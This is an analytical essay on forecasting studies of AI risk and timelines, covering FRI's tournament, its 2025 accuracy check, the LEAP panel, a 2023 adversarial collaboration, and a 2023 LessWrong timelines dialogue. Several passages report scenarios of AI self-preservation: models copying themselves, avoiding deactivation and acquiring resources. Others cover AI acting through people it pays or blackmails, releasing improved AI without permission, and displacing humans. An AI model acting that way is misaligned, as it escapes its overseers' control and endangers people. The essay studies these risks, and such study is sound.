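The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) reports that few people changed their minds, despite the payments for persuading others. The teams did bring superforecasters somewhat closer together. The standard deviation of their dates for advanced AI fell by 38% over the tournament, and that of their answers to the Bostrom question by 42%. AI domain experts moved further apart. Their standard deviation rose by 35% on advanced AI and 207% on Bostrom, although with only five experts, a single changed answer could have caused most of the increase.

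The organizers were puzzled that forecasts failed to converge, since they had paid people to persuade each other and participants had exchanged millions of words. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed journal version, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argue that participants, unlike ideal reasoners, had limited time and attention and may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, particularly on questions where they would not face an embarrassing result. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were.

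This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is ambiguous. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that the world may look fairly ordinary until close to the end would also make unremarkable forecasts for the next few years and extreme ones for later. The superforecasters risked as little embarrassment with their low forecasts for 2100 as the experts did with their high ones.

Another reason is that many of the short-run questions could not work as cruxes, because experts and superforecasters agreed on them but disagreed strongly about the long-run risks the questions were supposed to predict.

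Participants also blamed the format. Several recalled losing motivation because the tournament took so much time. By the time superforecasters and experts met, participants had been involved for months, and the rules no longer required them to post. One participant doubted that anyone changes their mind about such complicated subjects in comment threads, and had wanted to set up calls to examine the assumptions behind each side's numbers. Another wondered whether strong loyalty to the original teams had made people stubborn. FRI's next project, in 2023, used a much smaller group for this kind of closer discussion.

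### Objections to the design

About 19% of the superforecasters and 51% of the experts dropped out, leaving roughly 72 superforecasters and 39 experts. One reader of the results suggested that a months-long forecasting tournament is an odd thing for an academic to join, and that the experts who stayed were probably unusually open to unorthodox beliefs, such as the idea that AI might kill everyone.

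A related worry is how the experts were recruited. FRI contacted universities, AI companies and organizations working on existential risk, and also advertised on blogs and Twitter. Two independent analysts sorted applicants by their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. About 42% of the chosen experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters. The organizers conceded in their report that the experts who signed up were not representative of their fields, and they published domain experts' forecasts separately from those of other experts. This is a fair reply for anyone who reads the whole report, but it helps less with the headline comparison between experts and superforecasters, which many readers will take to be between AI researchers and good forecasters in general.

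Critics also doubted the incentives. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, which might push superforecasters' answers down, while experts might be protecting their reputations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* explains that the organizers tied most of the prize money to persuasive arguments, forecasts of smaller events that might lead up to a catastrophe, and predictions of what others would say. These payments encouraged people to take the discussion seriously but could not reward anyone for being right about 2100. Accuracy is slightly easier to reward in near-term forecasts.

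### The 2025 check

By the middle of 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) scores the forecasts on them. Four of these questions concerned AI. Three were about the benchmarks MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts), and the fourth was about the Olympiad gold medal. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the actual outcomes.

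| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Domain experts were closer than superforecasters on all four questions, and on average gave the actual outcomes two and a half times as much probability. They still thought each outcome less likely than not. Their probability for the Olympiad outcome was close to the 8% Christiano had given.

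An observer who initially trusted the two groups equally, and who scored them as Yudkowsky and Christiano scored their bet, would multiply the experts' weight by between two and four for each result, or by about 65 for all four. That is far too high because the results were not independent. Unexpectedly fast improvement in language models drove all of them, so they amount to little more than one surprise, and a factor of perhaps three or four seems reasonable. Even that is much stronger evidence than the Olympiad bet could provide.

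Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. Making a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while climate experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Machines removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Specialists in both AI and climate expected more progress in their own field than superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. The experts' lead on AI could come from real insight or from a general optimism that happened to be right in this period, and four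 questions are too few to tell which.

Individual superforecasters and domain experts did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. FRI attributes this partly to the many questions about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

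FRI found that the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The near-term scores therefore don't show whose long-run views to trust, though they cover bioweapons, energy and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and may be a poor measure of skill on AI in particular. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists, to which domain experts gave a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

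### The expert panel, 2025 and 2026

In 2025 FRI began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that it plans to run for three years. LEAP collects forecasts and written reasons from AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and others, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Although LEAP is not a debate, it shows what later happened to the gap between the XPT's two groups.

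*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of AI companies' warnings about imminent superintelligence. It also found that individual experts' uncertainty and disagreement between experts contributed about equally to the total variation. Groups with similar medians therefore still contain a great deal of internal disagreement.

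One of the panel's early questions had a flaw that affects how to read its later ones. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each as the best match for reality. The first version of the report presented the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, so 23% for the rapid scenario looked like a 23% chance that it would happen. But someone who was certain that progress would be moderate, and who expected a quarter of the panel to judge it rapid, would answer 25% for the rapid scenario while giving it no chance. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) rewrote the passage after criticism on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed in the replies to FRI's *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

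The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's ...* (2025) also objects that even the slowest scenario describes AGI or something close to it, so people who expect little progress had no suitable option to assign their probability to. The scenario's factory machines handle only repetitive tasks that need little adaptability, which is some evidence against the claim that it describes near-AGI. The complaint that panelists had no option for very slow progress is harder to dismiss.

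The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey wave of 20 April to 11 May 2026, in which panelists answered questions directly about AGI. AGI here means a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional from 2025 on at least 90% of the job's economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of them will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and the year in which they expect this if it happens.

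The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and a quarter after 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. Together, the experts' figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (80% × 50%), a 20% chance by 2039, and an unconditional median of around 2057. These implied figures are rough because they combine the medians of two separate answers.

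In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI fourteen years later than experts did, but they now expect AGI slightly sooner than experts do. On the Bostrom question, they gave a 20.5% probability by 2050, and their 2026 answers imply a little over 40% for a definition that is probably more demanding. The experts' probability went from 45.5% to about 40%. These shifts don't cleanly measure changes of mind, because the participants and the wording both changed, and LEAP's experts come from a wider range of fields than the XPT's. Still, the gap appears to have closed mainly because superforecasters' estimates rose.

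LEAP got better evidence by asking the same question twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. Panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. The target year was the same in both waves, so the passing of time cannot explain the rise. These superforecasters changed their ratings a good deal in nine months without being paid to argue, most likely because of what AI systems did in the meantime.

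Both groups may still be underestimating the pace of progress. In the same wave, the median expert expected AI to reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. For the end of 2026, their forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Three days before it closed, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching eight hours from there would take about 1.4 doublings, or roughly six months at four months per doubling and ten months at the older pace of seven. METR may have trouble confirming an eight-hour horizon, though, because a model that reached it would have a 50% horizon well beyond the range of the current tasks.

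## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

In April and May 2023, FRI ran a smaller follow-up to find out why the tournament's arguments had changed so few minds. Eleven people who thought AI very unlikely to destroy humanity this century and eleven who thought there was a serious chance of it spent eight weeks working out what would change their estimates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the project in detail in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which FRI released on 11 March 2024 along with a forum summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*.

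The main forecast was the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Participants also answered a few questions about when AI would become powerful, which bear most directly on timelines.

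### The participants and their work

FRI chose the sceptics from people who had put the chance of AI extinction below 1% in the 2022 tournament and had argued their case well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI wanted people likely to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested the first names, and FRI then looked more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

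FRI asked participants for three to ten hours a week and paid them by the hour. The median sceptic worked 80 hours, the most FRI would pay for, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The sceptics had more to read, including Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and other AI risk material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended. Most sceptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

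Most of the debate took place on an online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when the tone became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a one-to-one video call with someone from the other group, in which the two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The project was much closer to what Kahneman had in mind than the 2021 chats were, because its main task from the start was to find an agreed test.

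### How far the estimates moved

The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. Final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the sceptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned participants.

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to the response of governments and the public to AI. GPT-4 had just come out, politicians had started to discuss regulation, and many leading figures in AI had signed a public statement about the risk. One participant lowered their estimate from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Of the other three, one had learned more about how often species died out after humans arrived, one had moved some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason.

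The news probably contributed more to the five-point fall than the debate did. Their effects are hard to separate, however, because the sceptics had been arguing that society would react to dangerous AI, and the news that spring seemed to support this argument.

Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Excluding that correction, 15 of the 22 participants changed their estimates, but four of them moved away from the other side. Such mixed results are not unusual for the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had taken part in such projects, found that about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, 24% reported that they had not, and about 41% gave answers too complicated to classify. Those scholars usually had new experiments to look at, whereas FRI's participants had only arguments,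 forecasts and the news.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The participants might not have engaged with each other enough, or might have misunderstood each other's arguments. They might have expected different things to happen by 2030. They might have agreed about the next few years but not about the decades after. Or they might have disagreed about how to reason about the future in general, with AI as one example.

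To test for misunderstanding, FRI asked everyone at the end to name the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants summarised the sceptical case as saying that extinction requires many unprecedented things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, that the arguments for AI risk are mostly theoretical, and that people would notice and fix dangerous systems in time. The sceptics gave nearly the same list and added that 2100 is too soon.

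The sceptics summarized the other side about as well. They mentioned fast progress, the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend (the alignment problem), and careless companies under commercial pressure. They also mentioned instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. The main difference was that sceptics were much more likely to say a small chance of a terrible outcome justifies caution. Concerned participants rarely listed this among their best arguments, probably because they don't think the chance is small.

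This evidence rules out crude misunderstanding, but people can recite an argument without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Some participants said the other group still misunderstood them or had its facts wrong. Seven of the eleven sceptics were satisfied with the concerned group and one was dissatisfied, while six concerned participants were satisfied with the sceptics and three were dissatisfied. Rosenberg and colleagues call the evidence against a failure of engagement "moderate" in their summary and "strong" in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since the median concerned participant spent only about four hours a week on the project.

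### How the project scored a crux

The participants and FRI's staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. Every two weeks, FRI made forecasting questions from about eleven of the best, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of these 33 questions and about an hour on each of four more polished ones. For every question, they gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. FRI then used the law of total probability to calculate the probability of catastrophe if it didn't.

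It scored each question by its value of information, which is how much of a person's uncertainty the answer would be expected to remove. The following formula reproduces the scores in the report's examples:

VOI = H(p) − [c × H(p₁) + (1 − c) × H(p₀)]

Here p is the person's current probability of catastrophe, c is the probability that the event will happen, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of catastrophe if it does and if it doesn't. H(x) = −x log x − (1 − x) log(1 − x) measures the uncertainty in a probability x. It is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. FRI used logarithms because many of the sceptics' changes were between probabilities near zero, where a move from 0.1% to 0.2% may matter more than one from 15% to 18%.

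The best possible question would be whether the catastrophe happens, because its answer would remove all the uncertainty, H(p). FRI therefore also expressed each score as a percentage of H(p).

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good score with the example of a concerned person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person's estimate will change depending on an event that has a 20% chance of happening. It will drop to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers are coherent because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%. The person's uncertainty is now 0.81 bits. It would fall to 0.34 if the event happened and rise to 0.88 if it didn't, which averages 0.77. Learning whether the event happens is therefore expected to remove about 0.04 bits, or 5% of the current uncertainty, although there is a 20% chance that it would cut the person's estimate by three-quarters.

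For half of the concerned participants, the best question in the set was at least about this good. For half of the sceptics, the best question removed at least 9.5% of their uncertainty. Someone with a 1% estimate would get roughly that reduction from an event with a 20% chance of happening that would move the estimate to 3.37% if it happened and to 0.41% if it didn't. The sceptics' percentages are higher, but they started with much less uncertainty, so their estimates would move very little in absolute terms.

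The averaging rule also limits how far a confident sceptic can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot give more than a 10% chance to ever reaching 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Some questions had no value for a given person. FRI's *adversarial collab*, a public copy of the project's anonymized data and code, includes a sceptic called Eve (all names are aliases). She gave a 15% chance to a cyberattack that would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030. Her estimate of catastrophe was 3% whether or not the attack happened, so the question scored zero for her.

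### The question about dangerous capabilities

Because a question can inform both sides without bringing them closer together, FRI also scored how much each question would be expected to narrow the disagreement between two people, for all 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The question that scored best was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that the best AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild".

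It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 pairs, counting its ten-minute and one-hour versions together. The next-best question, about an AI that writes and releases better AI software without permission, was the best crux for seven.

The median pair for this question was Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, from the concerned group.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
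| Chance that evaluators find the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The gap would grow to 30.3 points if evaluators found the capabilities and shrink to 19.2 if they didn't. To weight these outcomes, FRI combined Blake's and Yael's probabilities of the finding by taking the geometric mean of their odds. Blake's odds of 0.176 and Yael's of 0.460 have a geometric mean of 0.285, which corresponds to a probability of 22.2%. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points.

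Rosenberg and colleagues put the expected remaining gap at 21.48 points, 5.35% less than the original 22.7. The two calculations differ slightly because they measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale and applied the resulting percentage to the original gap. By either calculation, learning the answer to the best question that 22 people found in eight weeks would be expected to bring this pair about one point closer.

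Even that point depends on how the two probabilities are combined. Blake's estimate of catastrophe hardly changes either way, so nearly all the movement is Yael's, and Yael's own probabilities imply no expected movement. If Yael's 31.5% for the finding is right, the expected gap remains 22.7 points. If Blake's 15% is right, it falls to about 20.9. For any pair in which the sceptic barely moves, the expected change in the gap is approximately

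(q − c) × (p₁ − p₀)

where q is the combined probability of the event, c is the concerned person's probability, and p₁ and p₀ are that person's estimates of catastrophe with and without the event. For Yael this is (0.222 − 0.315) × (30.5 − 19.4), or about minus one point. The gap shrinks when the concerned person expects an alarming event more than the sceptic does, because the sceptic's doubts make it more likely that the event won't happen and the concerned person will relax.

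The same arithmetic explains why the question expected to drive people furthest apart was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano, would say by 2030 that their estimate of the risk had halved. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, gave this a 20% chance, and would drop to 15% if it happened and rise to about 34% if it didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, gave it a 1% chance and wouldn't move either way. Combining their probabilities makes this outcome less likely than Riley thinks, so the expected gap between them grows from 30 points to about 33.

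Rosenberg and colleagues write that the METR question would not bring the two groups to a middle position. Most participants agreed that finding these capabilities would be a bad sign, and the median sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the median sceptic gave such a finding only a 1% chance, so most of the expected convergence comes from concerned participants becoming a little less worried as years pass without one. Some concerned participants also thought the finding would be partly reassuring, because it would mean that evaluators had caught the problem in time.

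### What each side would learn from

The sceptics and the concerned group mostly differed on which questions mattered most. The table gives median answers to some of the main questions, all about events by 2030. The last two columns give the probability of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Catastrophe, concerned | Catastrophe, sceptics |
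|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the dangerous capabilities | 25% | 1% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32.4% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 30% | 5% | 28% / 16.7% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are at declared war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 18.9% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
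| AI writes and releases better AI software unasked | 10% | 2% | 30% / 20.7% | 0.21% / 0.1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Several popular topics of debate scored zero for the median person on either side, including fast American economic growth, AI systems that write academic reviews and popular apps, and government rules requiring tests before release. Participants did not think 4% growth would be very surprising, and many saw no clear connection between growth and risk. Demonstrations of instrumental convergence also scored zero, probably because trivial examples could easily satisfy the question, although both groups thought the idea was important.

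Progress in AI capabilities was also a surprisingly weak crux. Both groups thought AI would probably be able to write long, bug-free programs by 2030, with sceptics at 70% and concerned participants at 65%. The median participant in each group would learn little about the risk of catastrophe from finding out whether it could. The sceptics already expected AI to improve a good deal and didn't think this dangerous, so fast progress alone might not worry them, though people arguing about timelines often assume it would.

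The question about superforecasters' opinions scored highest among the sceptics, and the one about alignment researchers' opinions scored highest among concerned participants for events by 2030. Each group would therefore learn most from seeing people like themselves change their minds. The concerned group would learn something from a change among superforecasters, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from a change among alignment researchers. Gus, a sceptic, explained that if those researchers couldn't convince him now, a later change in their views might not convince him either.

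Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly expected that whatever changes the minds of people they trust by 2030 would probably convince them too, rather than planning to defer to those people. That is reasonable, but it makes these questions less useful as cruxes. A superforecaster who says "I will worry when other superforecasters worry" hasn't identified an event that would cause the worry, so the other side can't look for one.

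### The dates: powerful AI by 2100, and 2045 against 2450

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also surveyed everyone about the long-run effects of AI. It defined "powerful AI" as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of American economists. This is close to what most people mean by AGI. The median sceptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave it 88%.

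The survey also asked when, if ever, participants expected AI to displace humans as the main force determining the future and to be at least as dominant over people as people were over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics expected something close to AGI this century, followed by at least 350 years in which people would stay in charge, so the 405-year gap does not measure the difference between the two groups' AGI timelines. The concerned group expected AI to take over soon after it surpassed people. If AI has to be powerful before it can displace humans, anyone who gives even odds to displacement by 2045 must also expect powerful AI by then. The sceptics' answer of 2450 sets no such limit, and a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 is compatible with a median of 2040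 or of 2080. These answers therefore constrain the concerned group's AGI timeline fairly well and the sceptics' much less.

A question about economic growth by 2070 allows a closer comparison of the two groups' timelines. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070, and the median sceptic gave 2%. Every sceptic gave a chance of 11.2% or less, and every concerned participant gave 15% or more. The sceptics may have expected powerful AI to arrive after 2070, or to arrive sooner but have only modest effects, and their answers to this question don't show which.

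Three sceptics in follow-up calls, and the others in writing, gave reasons to expect AI's effects to be modest. Even if AI can do more than 95% of cognitive tasks, the remaining few may be essential, as they have been for self-driving cars. Physical skill may be much harder to automate than reasoning, and an AI that wanted to control resources would need it. Systems might run short of useful training data, and two sceptics said they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data as people do. The median sceptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI will exist by 2100 but not be widely used, because of cost or a deliberate decision, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

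The concerned participants replied that AI could act through computers and through people it pays or blackmails, so robots might not be necessary. They also argued that an AI able to do research would speed up further AI research, leaving little time between human-level and much more capable systems. Yudkowsky and Christiano had a version of this argument over takeoff in 2021. In the 2023 collaboration, it accounts for much more of the disagreement than the date of AGI does.

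The wording of the displacement question probably added to the gap. A reader of the report asked whether displacement would include people deferring to AI advisers who truly represented their interests, gradually turning themselves into machines, or handing control to successors they had chosen carefully. Some sceptics expected humans and AI to merge in a way that didn't fit FRI's questions, so a sceptic who expects enormous change might still answer 2450 or "never". Some participants also didn't regard displacement as bad, so the answers don't measure how much people feared AI.

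FRI then asked about a broader set of bad outcomes that included extinction, AI cutting the population in half, and AI causing average life satisfaction to fall below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of these by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the whole thousand years, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one such outcome and the sceptics gave 30%. The sceptics' figures for the separate periods total nearly 40% rather than 30% because medians don't add exactly. Rosenberg and colleagues regard this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less over long horizons.

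The agreement is real, but part of it comes from the broader definition. A sceptic can reach 30% mostly by counting the chance of misery or population loss, without expecting AI ever to wipe people out. The groups remained far apart on extinction itself. Concerned participants gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100, and sceptics gave 0.02%. The agreement does show that few of the sceptics were complacent, and one said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

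### Different ways of reasoning

Rosenberg and colleagues' last explanation is that the groups differed in what they counted as good evidence. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and that people have survived for hundreds of thousands of years. They distrusted long theoretical arguments and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in a real system. The concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when a more intelligent species arrived. Both sides agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everyone or that people would survive alongside something much smarter than themselves.

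Teshi, one of the concerned participants, gave the clearest account of how this produces such different numbers. A sceptic lists the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiplies their probabilities, while a concerned person does the same with the things that must go right for humanity to survive. With five steps on each list and a 60% chance for every step, the first method gives about an 8% chance of extinction and the second about an 8% chance of survival. Neither calculation contains an error. The two sides disagree about which outcome to treat as the default and whether the steps are independent, since one cause could make several of them happen together.

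The worldview explanation is plausible, but it has the weakest evidence of the four. FRI didn't measure worldviews. Its researchers noticed a pattern in what people wrote and supported it with the finding that each group trusts its own kind of expert. They also noticed that the sceptics spent more time on each question and met more deadlines, and wondered whether personality was involved. The worldview explanation also rests partly on the failure of the others, so "worldview" could just as easily be a name for whatever the project failed to identify.

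### Objections to the design

FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so their failure to converge tells us little about how a typical researcher or forecaster would respond. The sceptics had already been through months of the 2022 tournament, so they had probably heard most of the arguments, and they still gave AI extinction less than a 1% chance. Colleagues had recommended the concerned participants for presenting their case well. These choices suit a study of what a well-argued disagreement looks like, but they make the project a poor test of whether debate can change minds in general.

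FRI also gave the sceptics essays by the other side and arranged sessions for them with experts on AI risk, but it describes no comparable programme for the concerned group. After the tournament, some people suspected that AI experts spend too much time with people who agree with them. The project tested this less thoroughly than it tested whether the sceptics had missed something.

Open Philanthropy did more than fund the work. Its staff suggested concerned participants and reading for the sceptics, one of the expert sessions was with its people, and its researchers would help judge whether AI had caused a catastrophe. Rosenberg and colleagues disclose all of this, and FRI had picked the sceptics from its own tournament. The result is also not one that an organization worried about AI would obviously want, since the reading and the sessions barely moved the sceptics.

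The definition of catastrophe drew criticism because it leaves out a permanent loss of control in which billions of people survive. One reader who otherwise shared the concerned group's views thought extinction about five times less likely than extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on it misleading. FRI's other questions partly address this. When it asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the concerned group's median was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%, so the groups still differed widely when the outcome allowed for survivors. Both medians were higher than on the original question, the sceptics' by a factor of ten, which suggests that the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains some, but not most, of the sceptics' confidence that AI won't cause extinction.

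The METR question has a similar problem. Avoiding deactivation could mean renting servers from several companies so that another copy starts when one goes down, or it could mean breaking into secure computing centres, which is far harder. James, a sceptic, pointed out that evaluators might find the capabilities in a form that only just met the criteria. When forecasting what a "yes" would mean, participants who think AI is dangerous may imagine a serious case, while sceptics may imagine a trivial one. Rosenberg and colleagues admit that some apparent disagreement about how to interpret an event may arise because people had different events in mind.

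They also have doubts about the conditional forecasts. In a ten-minute forecast, the median concerned participant said that two incidents of AI killing large and increasing numbers of people by 2030 would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. In the one-hour version, the figure was 17%, below their starting point, and individual answers ran from 6% to 90%. Several concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project because of the political response, although they had expected to learn little from new AI policies. FRI discarded thirteen logically incoherent forecasts, about 2% of the total. With only 22 people, most of the rankings of cruxes are not statistically reliable, although the few at the top of the concerned group's list held up better.

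### What 2030 can settle

Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, and FRI plans to use them to see which side forecast better. On the METR question, the median concerned participant gave 25% and the median sceptic gave 1%. If the question is scored like Yudkowsky and Christiano's Olympiad bet, a positive finding would give the concerned side log₂(25), or about 4.6 bits, and multiply an observer's trust in them by 25 relative to the sceptics. A negative finding would give the sceptics log₂(0.99/0.75), or 0.4 bits. Based on their own probabilities, the concerned side would expect to gain about 0.86 bits and the sceptics 0.35, compared with roughly 0.05 for each man in the Olympiad bet.

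That is a serious test of who understands AI in the 2020s, but a much weaker test of the dispute about 2100, because the median pair would expect to be only about a percentage point closer after learning the result. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much a group's success in 2030 should increase trust in its views on the rest of the century. They suggest that a future project might do better with fewer people who work especially well together, more time in person, and a team of researchers to help.

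## The 2023 written dialogue between Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil

FRI's 2023 project was mainly about risk, and it left it uncertain when its sceptics expected AGI. That November, the forum LessWrong published a much shorter exchange that was only about timelines. Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil typed to each other for three hours, and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, moderated. Kokotajlo was then on an OpenAI team that works on making models more capable, and Erdil was a researcher at Epoch AI.

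### Two questions and three medians

Habryka asked the participants in *AI Timelines* when AI systems would be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs and when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as now. Before the discussion, all three drew probability distributions over the year for each question. Habryka warned that the graphs were very rough, especially at the extremes, but the medians on remote jobs were too far apart for that to matter much.

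| Participant | Median wait until AI could replace 99% of remote jobs | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 4 years | 2027 |
| Cotra | 13 years | 2036 |
| Erdil | 40 years | 2063 |

The remote-jobs question served as the definition of AGI for most of the dialogue. It excludes physical work, and it is about when AI could replace the workers, not when employers will have replaced them, so someone who expects companies to adopt AI slowly could still give an early date.

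The energy question concerns a much more extreme change, a thousandfold increase. That is about ten doublings, which would take roughly 350 years at 2% growth a year. Doing it in 20 years would take average growth of 41% a year. Erdil said he was generally sceptical of arguments with such wild conclusions, because people can tell a compelling story for either side and he found it hard to judge between them. The reply was that wildness is a poor guide to truth compared with models and debates. Erdil likened his caution to that of a gambler who bets less than his own model recommends because the model has a good chance of being wrong. They then agreed to focus on remote jobs.

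### The model that Kokotajlo and Cotra shared

Cotra and Kokotajlo both used a compute-centric approach, which forecasts AGI from the computation needed to train it. They started from Cotra's biological anchors report, and by 2023 both relied on an extension of it by Tom Davidson, her colleague at Open Philanthropy.

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, measures progress in "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were extra computation:

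effective compute = software × operations per dollar × dollars spent

If algorithms become twice as efficient, every operation counts double. The three factors are the same trends that Cotra had used.

Cotra's report assumes that algorithms and chips improve at steady rates. Davidson's forum post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, describes two major changes to this assumption. First, progress depends on research spending, which rises faster as AGI gets closer. Second, AI systems do part of the research before AGI exists, which speeds up the final progress toward it.

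Davidson measures the last stretch from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to when it could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from automating the tasks and could do so within a year if they prioritized it. His best guess was that training the AI at the end takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training the AI at the start, though he found anything from 10 to 100 million times plausible.

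Davidson estimated that if AI gave no help with research, effective compute would grow about threefold a year, or half an order of magnitude, so it would take eight years to cross the four orders of magnitude. A more careful simulation that included various bottlenecks gave about 12 years. When he let AI do part of the research, the time fell to about 5 years. When he also allowed for his uncertainty about the inputs, the median fell to about 3.

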